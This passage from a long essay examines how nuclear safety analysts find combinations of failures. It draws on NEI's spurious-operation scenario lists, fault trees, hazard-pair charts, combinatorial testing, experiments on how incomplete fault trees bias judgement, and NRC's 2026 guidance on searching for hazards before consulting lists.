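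The paper does not give the number of exclusions that rest on each kind of feature, so we cannot work out how many of the 18 would return to the list under NEI's rule. Leibstadt is also a Swiss plant, and its analysts aimed to improve a PRA, not to meet US licensing guidance. They recorded their reasons for excluding scenarios in a spreadsheet, which could serve the same purpose as keeping the scenarios on a list, but only if the engineers who later move a cable or change a procedure consult it.

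The analysts were sometimes more cautious than the plant's staff. At Leibstadt, a command from the main control room requires simultaneous signals from two push-buttons, and operators thought a fire was unlikely to produce both. The analysts still treated false commands caused by fire as possible, because nobody can reliably predict which cable will fail first or how.

The review also led to at least one change in the PRA, although it did not add a new combination. A false signal can open the valves that rapidly lower the reactor's pressure. In the old model, operators could not close them again. The new model includes the chance that they do, which makes the risk estimate for that scenario less pessimistic.

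### What panels added in the United States

In the US, by contrast, panels did find scenarios that the list had missed. The best available measure of this is how the boiling-water list changed. NEI's draft of December 2008 has 72 scenarios, not counting numbers marked "Deleted", and the 2019 list has 89. Comparing the two lists entry by entry gives the following changes.

| Change to the boiling-water list | Number of scenarios |
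|---|---|
| In the December 2008 draft | 72 |
| Added before the first final list of May 2009 | 6 |
| Added in Revision 3, after plants' panels had used the list | 9 |
| Extra entries created by splitting old ones | 3 |
| Removed | −1 |
| In Revisions 3 and 4 | 89 |

The net increase of 17 therefore includes 15 scenarios with no counterpart in the draft, equal to about a fifth of the original number. The split between the two dates is inferred from NEI's summary of the Revision 3 changes, which includes the nine additions but not the other six.

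Some of the six later additions may not have been new. In the draft, 11 numbered entries contain only the word "Deleted" and, in most cases, a system code. Two of the six additions appear where the draft has deleted entries for the same systems. One is about a cooling pump that overheats because it has nowhere to send its water, and the other a high-pressure pump that feeds into low-pressure pipes and may burst them. The compilers may have removed these scenarios and then put them back. The draft gives no reasons for the deletions, so a reader in 2008 could not have judged whether they were right.

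Several of the nine scenarios added in Revision 3 as a result of the panels' work closely resemble scenarios already on the list. In one new entry, a cooling pump overfills the reactor and disables another pump, and an older entry describes the same event with the pumps' roles reversed. In another new entry, water drains from a storage tank to the pool beneath the reactor, and an older entry describes water flowing from the pool to the tank. A panel that checked whether each existing scenario could also happen in reverse would have found both additions.

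Three of the nine may need only a single spurious operation at some plants, according to NEI's notes. Ordinary fire analyses should already have included those cases, so their late addition suggests that engineers had overlooked some single operations as well as unusual combinations.

At least one addition to the list is less obvious. At a site where two reactors share electrical equipment, a fire might damage the control circuits of one reactor and prevent the safe shutdown of the other. A false accident signal at both reactors could also switch off some of the cooling pumps. An engineer who studies one reactor at a time could easily miss this scenario, which does not exist at a site with a single reactor. A site-specific review ought to find this kind of problem.

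No comparable count exists for pressurised-water reactors, because the 2008 draft contains only five example scenarios for them and some empty rows. Of the four additions in the later revision record, two are broad instructions to check every important pump or flow path for a certain kind of failure. The other two are more specific. In one, a pump fails because the reactor has lost pressure and the pump delivers water too fast. In the other, a false signal makes pumps draw from a sump that is still dry.

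These counts do not measure how many scenarios are still missing. Some additions are minor, and some only make an older entry more explicit. However, the list never included scenarios that panels found but did not report, or that NEI and the owners' groups decided not to add.

Inspections could provide a separate check, since inspectors may find scenarios that both the list and the panel have missed. Boulden describes an error with the small water tank, but the list already includes that scenario, so it is not an example of a missed one.

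Nobody appears to have systematically counted the scenarios that US panels added to their plants' lists, or those that inspectors later found missing. The same is true of the plants that adopted NFPA 805, whose panels searched for new scenarios in much the same way. The panels' reports should contain most of this information, because NEI asked panels to record every scenario they considered. Comparing the reports could show how often panels went beyond the list and whether several plants independently found the same missing scenario.

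## Why combinations of failures outgrow any list

The 89 scenarios on NEI's list for boiling-water reactors are already too many for a panel to discuss in detail. The number of ways in which a plant's parts could fail together is far larger. With n components, the number of different sets of k failures is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For pairs, this reduces to n(n − 1)/2, because each component can pair with n − 1 others and that count includes every pair twice.

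A hundred valves and pumps, a modest number for a nuclear plant, can fail in 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 sets of four. An engineer who spent one minute on each set of four, day and night, would need about seven and a half years.

### What the layout of a plant rules out

A single fire can cause only a few of these combinations. Suppose the 100 components and their cables lie in ten fire areas, with ten components in each, and walls keep any fire inside one area. Each area then contains C(10, 2) = 45 pairs, so the whole plant has 450 pairs that one fire could disable.

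| Components failing together | Anywhere in the plant | In one fire area | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 450 | 9% |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1,200 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 2,100 | 0.05% |

Knowing the layout helps most with the largest combinations. Reviewing the remaining sets of four at one minute each would take 35 hours, which is tedious but possible.

The compilers of a generic list cannot make this reduction, because cables run through different rooms at every plant. They have to choose a few dozen combinations out of millions, mostly from experience. An engineer with the cable drawings can start from the 450 pairs and ask which matter.

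Real plants are less neatly divided than this example. If each component's cable passes through two fire areas, every area contains 20 components, and up to 1,900 pairs and 48,450 sets of four share an area and could fail in a single fire. In the main control room, where many cables meet, a fire could cause most of the original combinations. The layout also helps only with hazards that stay in one place, unlike an earthquake, which shakes all ten areas at once.

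### How software finds the combinations that matter

Another way to shorten the work is to ignore combinations that contain a smaller one that is already harmful. Engineers do this with fault trees. Here is a small one for the laundry's hot-water tank. The tank bursts if either of these happens:

- its corroded wall gives way at normal pressure
- the burner keeps firing **and** the pressure cannot escape
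  - the burner keeps firing if the thermostat sticks **or** the gas valve jams open
  - the pressure cannot escape if the relief valve jams **or** somebody has capped its outlet

The tree has five basic events, each of which may or may not happen, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The tank bursts in 25 of them. Each of those 25 contains at least one of five sets, which engineers call minimal cut sets: the corroded wall alone, or one of the two burner faults paired with one of the two relief faults. The events in a minimal cut set are together enough to cause the unwanted event, but if any one of them does not happen, the rest cannot cause it.

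Software finds minimal cut sets by working down from the top of the fault tree. At an "or" gate, it splits a set into one set for each input. At an "and" gate, it puts all the inputs into the same set. When only basic events remain, it deletes any set that contains a smaller one. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) as the leading source on the technique.

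The software can produce combinations that nobody had considered. An engineer might include the capped outlet after hearing of a case where the outlet was capped and the thermostat stuck. The software will also pair the capped outlet with the jammed gas valve.

A PRA of a whole plant produces so many minimal cut sets that the software keeps only those more likely than a chosen cut-off. Suppose three pumps each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the plant needs them once every ten years. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in ten billion years. With a cut-off of one in a billion per year, the software drops this combination.

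### When one cause defeats several parts

If 1% of the pump failures come from something that affects all three, such as a technician filling them with the wrong oil, all three fail together once in 100,000 attempts, or once in a million years of operation. That is 10,000 times as often as before, and well above the cut-off.

Analysts allow for this by adding an event to the fault tree for the failure of all three pumps from a shared cause. They estimate its probability from plant records. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) provides such estimates for the NRC from common-cause failure data up to 2020.

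An analyst who uses failure records does not need to name the cause. A failure caused by the wrong oil counts towards the estimate even if nobody modelling the next plant thinks of oil. But analysts still have to decide which parts to group, and they usually group similar parts that do the same job. A pump and a valve with cables in the same tray would not normally be grouped, so fire panels have to run the PRA again with fire damage assumed.

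Analysts can test a cut-off by lowering it and checking whether the total risk changes. This shows whether many small contributions add up to a large one, but it does not reveal a missing common cause. The failure of all three pumps would reappear in the results at one in ten billion, and analysts would have no reason to examine it further.

### Interactions that fell between separate analyses

Analyses can also miss combinations when different people study different hazards. The NRC studies problems that affect many plants as separate "generic issues", and its staff usually had to limit the scope of each. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that advises the NRC, became concerned that these limits left gaps. For example, it thought neither the work on earthquakes nor the fire regulations dealt adequately with fires started by an earthquake.

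In 1986 the NRC began the Multiple System Responses Program, later known as Generic Issue 172, to collect such concerns. Reviewers read correspondence and meeting minutes from three earlier issues and some related programmes. They wrote down each concern as specifically as they could, without judging whether it was valid. Their October 1989 report listed 21 potential safety issues.

Many of the 21 involve one event that defeats several safeguards. An earthquake might set off fire sprinklers in several rooms and wet the backup equipment, whereas existing analyses generally treated an accidental discharge as a single, independent event. Steam from a broken pipe might travel through a ventilation duct into a room whose equipment could not withstand it.

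The NRC did not make any of the 21 a separate new issue. It left 11 to programmes in which operators examined their own plants for weaknesses, and dropped the other ten. Eight of these ten were already covered by existing issues or other NRC work, resolving one would have reduced risk negligibly, and the NRC considered the steam problem a matter of complying with an existing rule. It closed the whole issue in January 2002, more than 12 years after the list appeared.

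Some of these decisions look weaker than others. The steam rule requires equipment to withstand the conditions at its location, but the concern was that engineers might not have thought of the duct, and the rule does not help with that unless somebody checks for ducts.

Another of the dropped items described fires that cause hot shorts, making valves open and pumps run, and that damage several control systems at once. The NRC's reasons for dropping it deal with water and smoke and do not mention hot shorts. Less than three years after the staff reported its conclusions to the advisory committee in June 1994, the NRC told NEI that plants had to consider multiple spurious operations. The reviewers had identified much of this problem by 1989, but when the NRC dropped the item, it set the problem aside along with the parts that other work covered.

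The staff also dropped a concern about equipment operating at the wrong time or in an unexpected order. It had reviewed past events and found that human error was the main cause and that many of the events only shut down the reactor, generator or turbine. The review is reasonable evidence about common events but provides little evidence about rare ones.

Leaving 11 concerns to individual plants made sense where the danger depended on local pipes and drains. On flooding, the NRC staff argued that any problem would probably come from weaknesses at specific plants, so a general rule would not help much. But the NRC had concluded in earlier work on interactions between systems that even an expensive search of a whole plant would not give high assurance of finding "all, or even most" of the harmful interactions.

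### Charts of paired hazards

Since then, specialists in natural hazards have tried to cover combinations more systematically. At Fukushima in 2011, familiar hazards combined when an earthquake shook the plant, caused a tsunami and set off a landslide that cut the plant off from the electricity grid. In response, a European project called ASAMPSA_E produced a list of external hazards, meaning those that arise outside a plant's own systems, and a chart of the links between them. The whole project involved more than 100 experts from 31 organisations, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*.

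*Hazards and hazard combinations relevant for the safety of nuclear power plants* (Decker, Brinkman and Raimond, 2017) describes a list of 73 natural hazards, from earthquakes to infestations, and 24 man-made ones, such as pipeline accidents. It gives 5,151 possible pairs. That matches 102 items, whereas 97 hazards would form 4,656 pairs, so its chart presumably divides some hazards further.

The chart's main use is to separate linked pairs of hazards from pairs that could only coincide. The experts ruled out 82 pairs, such as extreme heat and surface ice, and identified 577 links. In some links, one hazard causes another or is needed for it. These links have a direction. For example, a storm surge can erode a coast, but the erosion does not cause the surge. In other links, the hazards share a cause. A cold front can bring high wind, lightning, heavy rain and hail together, even though the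 front may not count as a hazard.

Hazards coincide far more often when they share a cause. Suppose two unrelated hazards each occur once in 100 years and last for one day. They would overlap about once in 1.8 million years. If a storm usually causes both, they would occur together about once a century. Unrelated hazards also overlap more often when one lasts longer. If one of the two lasts 90 days, as a drought might, they would overlap about once in 40,000 years.

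A chart of pairs also works in other fields. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Hazardous Materials Car Placement in a Train* (1992) covers 102 dangerous cargoes, which make 5,151 pairs. Its analysts judged 1,210 of them chemically incompatible. Most involved acids or caustics, so a railway could avoid many of the incompatible pairs with a few simple rules about those cargoes.

Larger combinations need more work. There are 171,700 triples among 102 items, too many to chart sensibly. Users can instead follow links between hazards, such as those from an earthquake to a tsunami and to a landslide. They still have to work out what the three would do together at their own plant. They can drop the tsunami if the plant is inland and the landslide if there are no slopes nearby.

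Decker and colleagues call the list exhaustive because it includes every type of hazard cited in earlier documents by international bodies and others. That is a good way to avoid losing known hazards, but it can't show that the earlier documents were complete. The links between hazards also rest on expert opinion. If the experts overlooked a link, two connected hazards occurring together would look like a rare coincidence on the chart.

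### Testing many combinations at once

Software testers have a different solution, which is to cover many combinations with each test. A program with 20 inputs that can each take ten values has 10²⁰ possible combinations, too many to test. But each test sets all 20 inputs, so it tries 190 pairs of values and 4,845 sets of four. If each failure depends on only a few inputs, a well-chosen set of tests can trigger every failure without anyone listing the dangerous combinations.

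A system with three on-off switches is enough to show the method, known as combinatorial testing:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

The four tests cover all four possible settings of any two of the three switches. Testing every setting of all three would take eight tests, so this halves the work. However, the four tests would miss a fault that appears only when all three switches are on.

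The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows that 13 tests cover every three-way combination of ten on-off settings, while testing all combinations would take 1,024. For 34 settings, 33 tests are enough, instead of 17 billion. The number of tests grows roughly as vᵗ log n, where n is the number of inputs, v the number of values each can take and t the size of the combinations. Adding inputs therefore requires few extra tests, but covering combinations one size larger multiplies the number of tests by about v.

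Engineers could not apply the same method directly to component failures in a power plant. If each of 100 components is either working or failed, a typical test would have about half of them failed. The plant would almost certainly fail too, so engineers would learn nothing about any specific pair of failures.

How large t needs to be depends on how many factors combine to cause real failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing scientific data in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), and compared them with earlier studies. The 2010 guide brings together figures for six kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that can be triggered by no more than the stated number of factors.

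| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | – | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

Researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, and the rest occurred naturally. No failure needed more than six factors. Simple failures are probably overrepresented in the data, because only 109 of 342 medical device recalls had enough detail to count the factors, and a failure with a complicated cause is harder to describe fully. The reports also can't include a combination that has never occurred in use or testing.

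Later work partly supports this suspicion. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) found in *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* that bugs with indirect causes, which are usually hard to reproduce, tend to involve more factors.

*A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues, 2016) provides an independent check. The researchers collected 135 faults in 24 open-source systems that appear only with certain settings. They excluded faults found by existing sampling methods, since including them would favour those methods. About 83% of the faults involved one or two settings, fewer than 5% involved more than four, and one involved seven. Tests covering every five-way combination of settings still found all 135, because each test also includes some larger combinations by chance.

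That result applied to one source file at a time, with no restrictions on which settings can go together. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has over 12,000 settings and hundreds of thousands of restrictions on combining them. Those settings form at least 288 billion triples. When Medeiros and colleagues included the restrictions, they could not generate three-way tests for Linux even with 120 gigabytes of memory.

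The clearest contrary result comes from Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues (2020), who planted faults in 37 programs that Bombardier used to control trains, in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*. They had expected to find over 90% of the faults, but tests of all pairs found 52% on average, three-way tests 57% and four-way tests about 60%. The differences between the three kinds of test were not statistically significant.

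They suggest that timing may be one reason, at least for the parts of the code that the tests never reached. These programs depend on receiving the right values at the right moments, and a test that sets every input once does not reproduce that. Kuhn and colleagues had warned in 2004 that the method might work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. Planted faults may also differ from natural ones, so 60% is not a reliable estimate for trains in service. The warning about sequences also applies to reactor fires, where the order in which valves move can determine whether a pump survives.

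### Elements missing from the model

Fault trees, hazard charts and combinatorial tests all combine elements that somebody has already put into a model. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally for software, including language models and other AI systems, which testers now test this way too. The tester first writes down the inputs, their possible values and any restrictions. In the paper's example, the inputs are an operating system, a browser, a network and a database. They have 34 permitted combinations, and nine tests cover every permitted pair of values. Screen size is not one of the inputs, so even testing all 34 combinations could miss a fault that depends on it.

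Leaving out a value can also cause tests to miss a failure. Testers often have to divide a continuous quantity, such as pressure, into a few ranges and try one value from each. If the program fails only in a narrow part of one range, the tests may miss the failure even though the model includes pressure.

NIST attributes a fatal crash involving a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Four-way tests could have included this combination, but only if somebody had already chosen to vary all four factors, and that choice is much easier to make after the crash.

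NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it notes that they cannot guarantee finding every defect. The description is fair for faults that depend on the chosen inputs and values, but not for faults that involve an input the tester forgot.

The number of combinations missed by overlooking one component also grows with the size of the combinations. Suppose the plant with 100 components really has 101, and the engineers overlooked one. Their model then lacks 100 pairs, 4,950 triples and 161,700 sets of four. The software would still report that it had checked every combination, because it counts only combinations of the 100 components in the model.

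## How a list affects what its readers think of

Engineers can add a missing component to a model if they notice it is missing, which may depend on what they were shown at the start. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Regulatory Guide 1.247, "Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results"* (2021), a letter to the NRC's staff about risk assessments for new kinds of reactor, refers to "ample research" showing that an analyst who starts with an existing list will suffer significant anchoring bias. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. The committee thought analysts tended to take the old list and remove the events that did not apply to the new design.

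The experiments closest to this claim are about cars, and they measured something slightly different.

### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people evaluate a fault tree for a car that fails to start. They varied three aspects of the tree's structure. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, later described the results relevant here, which come from trees with some of the main branches removed.

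The full tree had six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. One group saw the full tree. Another saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and a third saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All three groups read in their instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

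The table gives the average number of delays, out of 100, that each group attributed to each cause.

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
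| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other", to agree with the full-tree group | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students with the full tree attributed 7.8 delays to "all other problems" and 39 to the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those last three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8 delays to "all other problems", but they attributed 14.

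Students with one shortened tree answered almost as if the three missing causes did not exist. If we delete those causes from the full-tree estimates and scale up the rest to total 100, the battery gets 43.2, exactly what these students gave it, and "all other problems" gets 12.8, close to their 14. Students with the other shortened tree allowed a little more for missing causes. They gave "all other problems" 22.7, while the same calculation gives 16.7.

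The psychologists repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and attributed 6 delays to "all other problems". Sixteen saw the tree without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief. To agree with the first group, they should have attributed 44.1 delays to "all other problems", but they attributed only 21.5. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people.

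Mechanics who had completely forgotten the missing causes would have answered 9.7. The actual mechanics' answers were about a third of the way from there to the consistent answer, compared with about 4% of the way for students with the same tree. With only 29 mechanics in the study, this difference could be partly luck, but it is not small. The mechanics still gave the missing causes less than half the weight they should have.

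These comparisons judge people's estimates against other people's estimates, not against garage records. The experiment therefore tests whether people who see different trees agree with each other, not which group was closer to the truth. If batteries cause half of all starting failures, the students with the full tree were badly wrong about batteries. The full tree may also have omitted some causes, in which case all the groups may have given "all other problems" too small a share.

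A second study found the same insensitivity. People who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of the probability of a starting failure from any cause than people who saw the full tree. This is worrying for risk assessment because someone has to choose a probability for Kaplan and Garrick's extra line, which covers unlisted scenarios. If engineers behave like the mechanics, they will probably choose one that is too small.

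### Three explanations

The psychologists' own explanation is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They illustrate it with a study in which people estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. People estimated 564 deaths from tornadoes, when the true figure was about 99, and 1,476 from diabetes, when the true figure was about 39,000. Two newspapers, checked for alternate months over a year, had reported 61 deaths from tornadoes and one from diabetes.

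A branch on a fault tree, like a news story, could make specific problems easier to think of. The words "ignition system" may remind a reader of worn spark plugs or damp wiring, while "all other problems" brings nothing particular to mind.

But people could also have good reasons for giving the last category a low number. They may be unsure where a cause belongs. A student who thinks of a corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor, but finds no branch for the starting system, might count it under "battery". The last category would then get a lower number even though the student had not forgotten the cable. People may also assume that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and included the main causes, so whatever remains must be minor. That would be a sensible inference if the person who drew the tree was competent.

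Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They isolated availability by observing people generate causes of a fault, assessed ambiguity by having people sort causes into categories, and tested credibility by varying the cover story that went with the tree. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity added to the problem wherever a tree's designers could not eliminate it. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimation to credibility.

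The finding about ambiguity applies to safety analysis. An engineer who thinks of an odd kind of pipe break may file it under "pipe break" and move on.

I am more hesitant to apply the finding about credibility to nuclear plants, because no cover story in a laboratory experiment has the authority of a list that an industry spent years compiling and a regulator partly endorsed.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* is a later set of four experiments that complicates the explanation from availability.

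*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) supports the impression that the mechanics did better than the students. In that study, people who knew more about the subject were less biased and more accurate than people who knew less, although they still did not allow fully for what was missing.

Another of the experiments varied how many reasons for failure people had to produce before making their estimates. Those who had to produce only a few gave "all other problems" a higher share than those who had to produce many. If people had counted the examples they could recall, those who produced many should have given the higher share. Producing many reasons felt harder, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other problems existed. The last two experiments found this effect in people who knew relatively little about the subject, while those who knew more relied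 on the reasons they had recalled.

A safety panel could make the same mistake. Suppose its chair asks everyone for ten hazards not on the list, and most members can think of only four. The less experienced members may conclude that the list is nearly complete, though they have learned only that thinking of hazards is hard.

### Estimating what is missing and finding it

Participants in the car experiment had to supply a number for "all other problems" but did not have to say what those problems were. A safety analyst, by contrast, has to identify the missing hazards.

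A person can be good at estimating how much a list leaves out without being good at finding what it leaves out, or the reverse. In the laundry with the gas-fired tank, the manager might say that only 5% of serious accidents would come from something not on the trade association's list, but then walk past the burner and notice the drums of solvent. A consultant might say 50%, which could be closer to the truth, but never visit the basement and so miss the drums.

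Estimating how much risk comes from unlisted hazards and finding those hazards both depend partly on what comes to mind, so experiments in which people generate causes are relevant to safety work. A low estimate can also end a search early, since there is little reason to spend another day looking for hazards that supposedly account for 5% of the risk. But a student answering a questionnaire has only memory to draw on, while an expert panel has drawings, guide words, colleagues from other disciplines and several days, any of which may bring up a hazard that nobody remembered.

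Shaklee and Fischhoff came closer to studying how people search for causes. In five experiments on how people explain an event that may have several causes, they distinguished three patterns: people may ask about all the possible causes before judging any, settle the role of one cause before going on to the next, or settle the role of one and stop. Stopping after one cause would be the dangerous pattern in a hazard review. In the first three experiments, however, the researchers first named two or three possible causes, then asked which question would help most in explaining the event. These experiments can show whether people neglect a cause they have been told about, but not whether they would think of an unmentioned one.

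Many accidents show that experts miss hazards. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At Browns Ferry, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their cables had not been kept apart. Neither case shows that a list was to blame, since the designers might have missed the same hazards without one.

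The evidence from the reactor fire panels is similarly ambiguous. Several of the scenarios they added to the boiling-water list were close relatives of existing entries. The panels may have searched mainly for scenarios similar to those on the list. Alternatively, most of the scenarios the compilers missed may have been similar to familiar ones, so that any competent panel would have found them. Testing these explanations would require giving one panel the list and a comparable panel only the drawings, then comparing what they found.

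### What the committee's references measured

The advisory committee gives no citation for its sentence about "ample research". Of the ten references at the end of the letter, seven are NRC guides and engineering standards for PRA, and three concern human judgement.

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) is mainly about how people perceive dangers they already know about. Students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business and community club, and experts all rated the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power. The League members and the students put nuclear power first, while the club members put it eighth. The experts' ratings closely followed the estimated number of deaths, but the lay groups' ratings did so only moderately. Participants also scored each activity on nine characteristics, such as whether people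 face the danger voluntarily. None of these tasks involved looking for hazards, though the article does cite the 1978 fault-tree study about a car that will not start.

The remaining two are a 1975 article by Hogarth on how people assess subjective probabilities and a 2004 article by Forester and colleagues on obtaining estimates from experts for ATHEANA, a method of analysing human error. Both titles refer to making estimates, which is again different from thinking of the events to estimate.

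The letter's references therefore support a narrower claim than it makes. People who see an incomplete list tend to underestimate what it omits, and experience reduces this error but does not eliminate it. It is plausible that they also find fewer of the missing items than they would without the list, but the fault-tree experiments did not test that.

The committee calls the effect "anchoring", but the experiments point to availability, and the difference also matters because the two have different remedies. If analysts stay too close to a list because they started from it, they should begin without one, as the committee recommends. If unlisted hazards do not come to mind, more prompts should help, such as a second list from another industry.

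### When a list does more good than harm

The car experiment also supports the use of lists, because listing a cause was enough to make students consider it. Students who saw a branch for the ignition system attributed 14 of every 100 delays to it, while those who didn't see it answered as though ignition faults were very rare.

Whether a list helps overall depends on how much it covers and how much it discourages further searching. Let *c* be the share of important hazards on the list, *u* the share that engineers would find without it, and *r* the share of the unlisted hazards that they find after reading it. Using the list gives them more hazards in total if

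c + (1 − c) × r > u

Suppose engineers without a list would find 60 of a plant's 100 important hazards. With a list that includes 70 of them, they do better even if they look no further. With a list that was written for a different sort of plant and includes only 40, they do better only if they find more than 20 of the other 60 themselves. If reading the list cuts the share of unlisted hazards they find from 60% to 20%, they find 12 of those 60, for a total of 52 instead of 60.

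The formula treats all hazards as equally important, which overstates the list's value. A generic list is best at covering hazards common to many plants, and it will never include the solvent drums beside one laundry's burner. If readers search less carefully because they have a list, they will mostly miss local hazards like this one, which engineers at other plants are unlikely to find for them.

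For fires at existing US reactors, the list probably did more good than harm. Many engineers had been assuming that spurious operations happened one at a time, so without the list they would have found few combinations. The advisory committee, however, was writing about reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Lists drawn up for water-cooled plants presumably cover a smaller share of those reactors' hazards, and an analyst who only crossed out the entries that did not apply could miss many hazards.

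## Searching for hazards first and comparing with lists afterwards

In March 2026 the NRC followed the committee's advice and issued Regulatory Guide 1.254, on how to choose the events that a safety analysis must cover for any type of nuclear plant. The NRC advises designers to start with "a blank sheet of paper" and to bring in predefined lists only later. These lists are the Standard Review Plan, the applications for earlier plants, and old PRAs.

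The NRC gives three reasons for searching for hazards before consulting lists. Analysts who start from a list may carry over assumptions about how a plant is built or behaves without noticing. They also tend to ask which listed events apply rather than which events are missing. Finally, the list may be out of date. Updating the list would fix only the last problem. Even a new list for water-cooled reactors would treat a coolant leak and fuel damage as separate problems, but in some molten-salt reactors the fuel is dissolved in the coolant, so the two leak out together.

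### What the advisory committee asked for

The NRC reprints passages from four of the committee's letters. In October 2019 the committee wrote that people tend to believe new designs are perfect, especially designs meant to eliminate the failures that dominated the old ones. It suggested asking "how could I make this system fail", using something like HAZOP, and applying FMEA to whole systems instead of single components. A year later it wanted applicants with novel designs to make up for gaps in knowledge by searching systematically for hazards, with no preconceptions.

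In May 2021 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said the NRC should require a search for hazards before any comparison with lists. It also wanted a licensing route with extra testing and monitoring, as for a prototype, which might reveal hazards that a search on paper had missed. In an October 2021 letter, the committee said it was disappointed that the NRC's staff had offered no guidance on making lists of initiating events more complete. It thought analysts should afterwards compare their results with lists for existing reactors "and even other industries".

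The 2026 guide follows most of this advice, but the comparison it describes covers only other nuclear plants. The guide is not binding, so applicants may use another method if they can justify the result. Older licensing rules require applicants for water-cooled reactors to compare their design with the Standard Review Plan and describe every difference, although they need not comply with the plan. They have no legal duty to also search for hazards without using a list like this one.

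### The procedure, step by step

The procedure has 25 steps. The first is to assemble a team of at least three people, to give it a reasonably broad view. Together they need to know about licensing, design, construction, operation, reactor physics, the flow of heat and fluids, reliability, methods of finding hazards, and anything peculiar to the technology. Few groups of three would have all this expertise. The team also sets up quality control, although the NRC's formal quality-assurance requirements apply only to the final selection of events. This limit is a little odd, because an event that the search misses may never reach the selection.

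The team then collects information about the plant, its operating states and its site. It looks for every source of radioactivity, including spent fuel, waste systems and, in a molten-salt reactor, any equipment that processes the fuel while the reactor runs. For each source, it identifies the barriers that contain the radioactive material. It also looks for chemicals that could mix with that material or affect how the plant responds to an accident.

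The team next identifies the safety functions, such as removing heat and controlling the nuclear reaction. It works out which equipment and operator actions perform each function, and how well they must work. Before listing any accidents, the team also defines how a sequence can end, either in a release or in a safe, stable state.

The team chooses its search techniques only at this point. The NRC recommends considering a mixture, especially for designs with little operating experience. Some techniques, such as HAZOP and FMEA, work forwards from a fault to its effects, and others work backwards from an unwanted outcome. The search has to cover equipment failures, fires, floods, earthquakes, nearby industry, and events that affect several reactors at once. Fire panels added a multi-reactor scenario to the boiling-water list only in Revision 3, whereas this procedure requires the team to look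 for such events.

The team groups events that would need a similar response, and may use the worst case to represent each group. This can protect against omissions, because a plant that can survive a large leak may also survive a smaller one that nobody listed. But the worst case has to be worst in every respect for this to work, and designers' old focus on large pipe ruptures shows how easily smaller breaks can be neglected.

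After the grouping, the team reviews operating experience and earlier analyses of other designs, and adds any events it missed. An independent review follows. A peer review of the applicant's PRA would count as this review, but the applicant can file before having one if it justifies the quality of the PRA, which it can do with a self-assessment. The team then repeats the same stages for event sequences.

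At the end, the team sorts the sequences into the categories that the licensing rules use, without dropping any, and picks the most demanding cases in each category. In step 24, the team compares its results with predefined lists and has to justify any differences. This presumably means mainly explaining why a listed event is absent. Taken literally, it also means justifying each event that the team found but the list lacks, which is strange because the search is meant to find such events. After a final independent review, the team repeats the work as the design develops.

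### One system, searched in two ways

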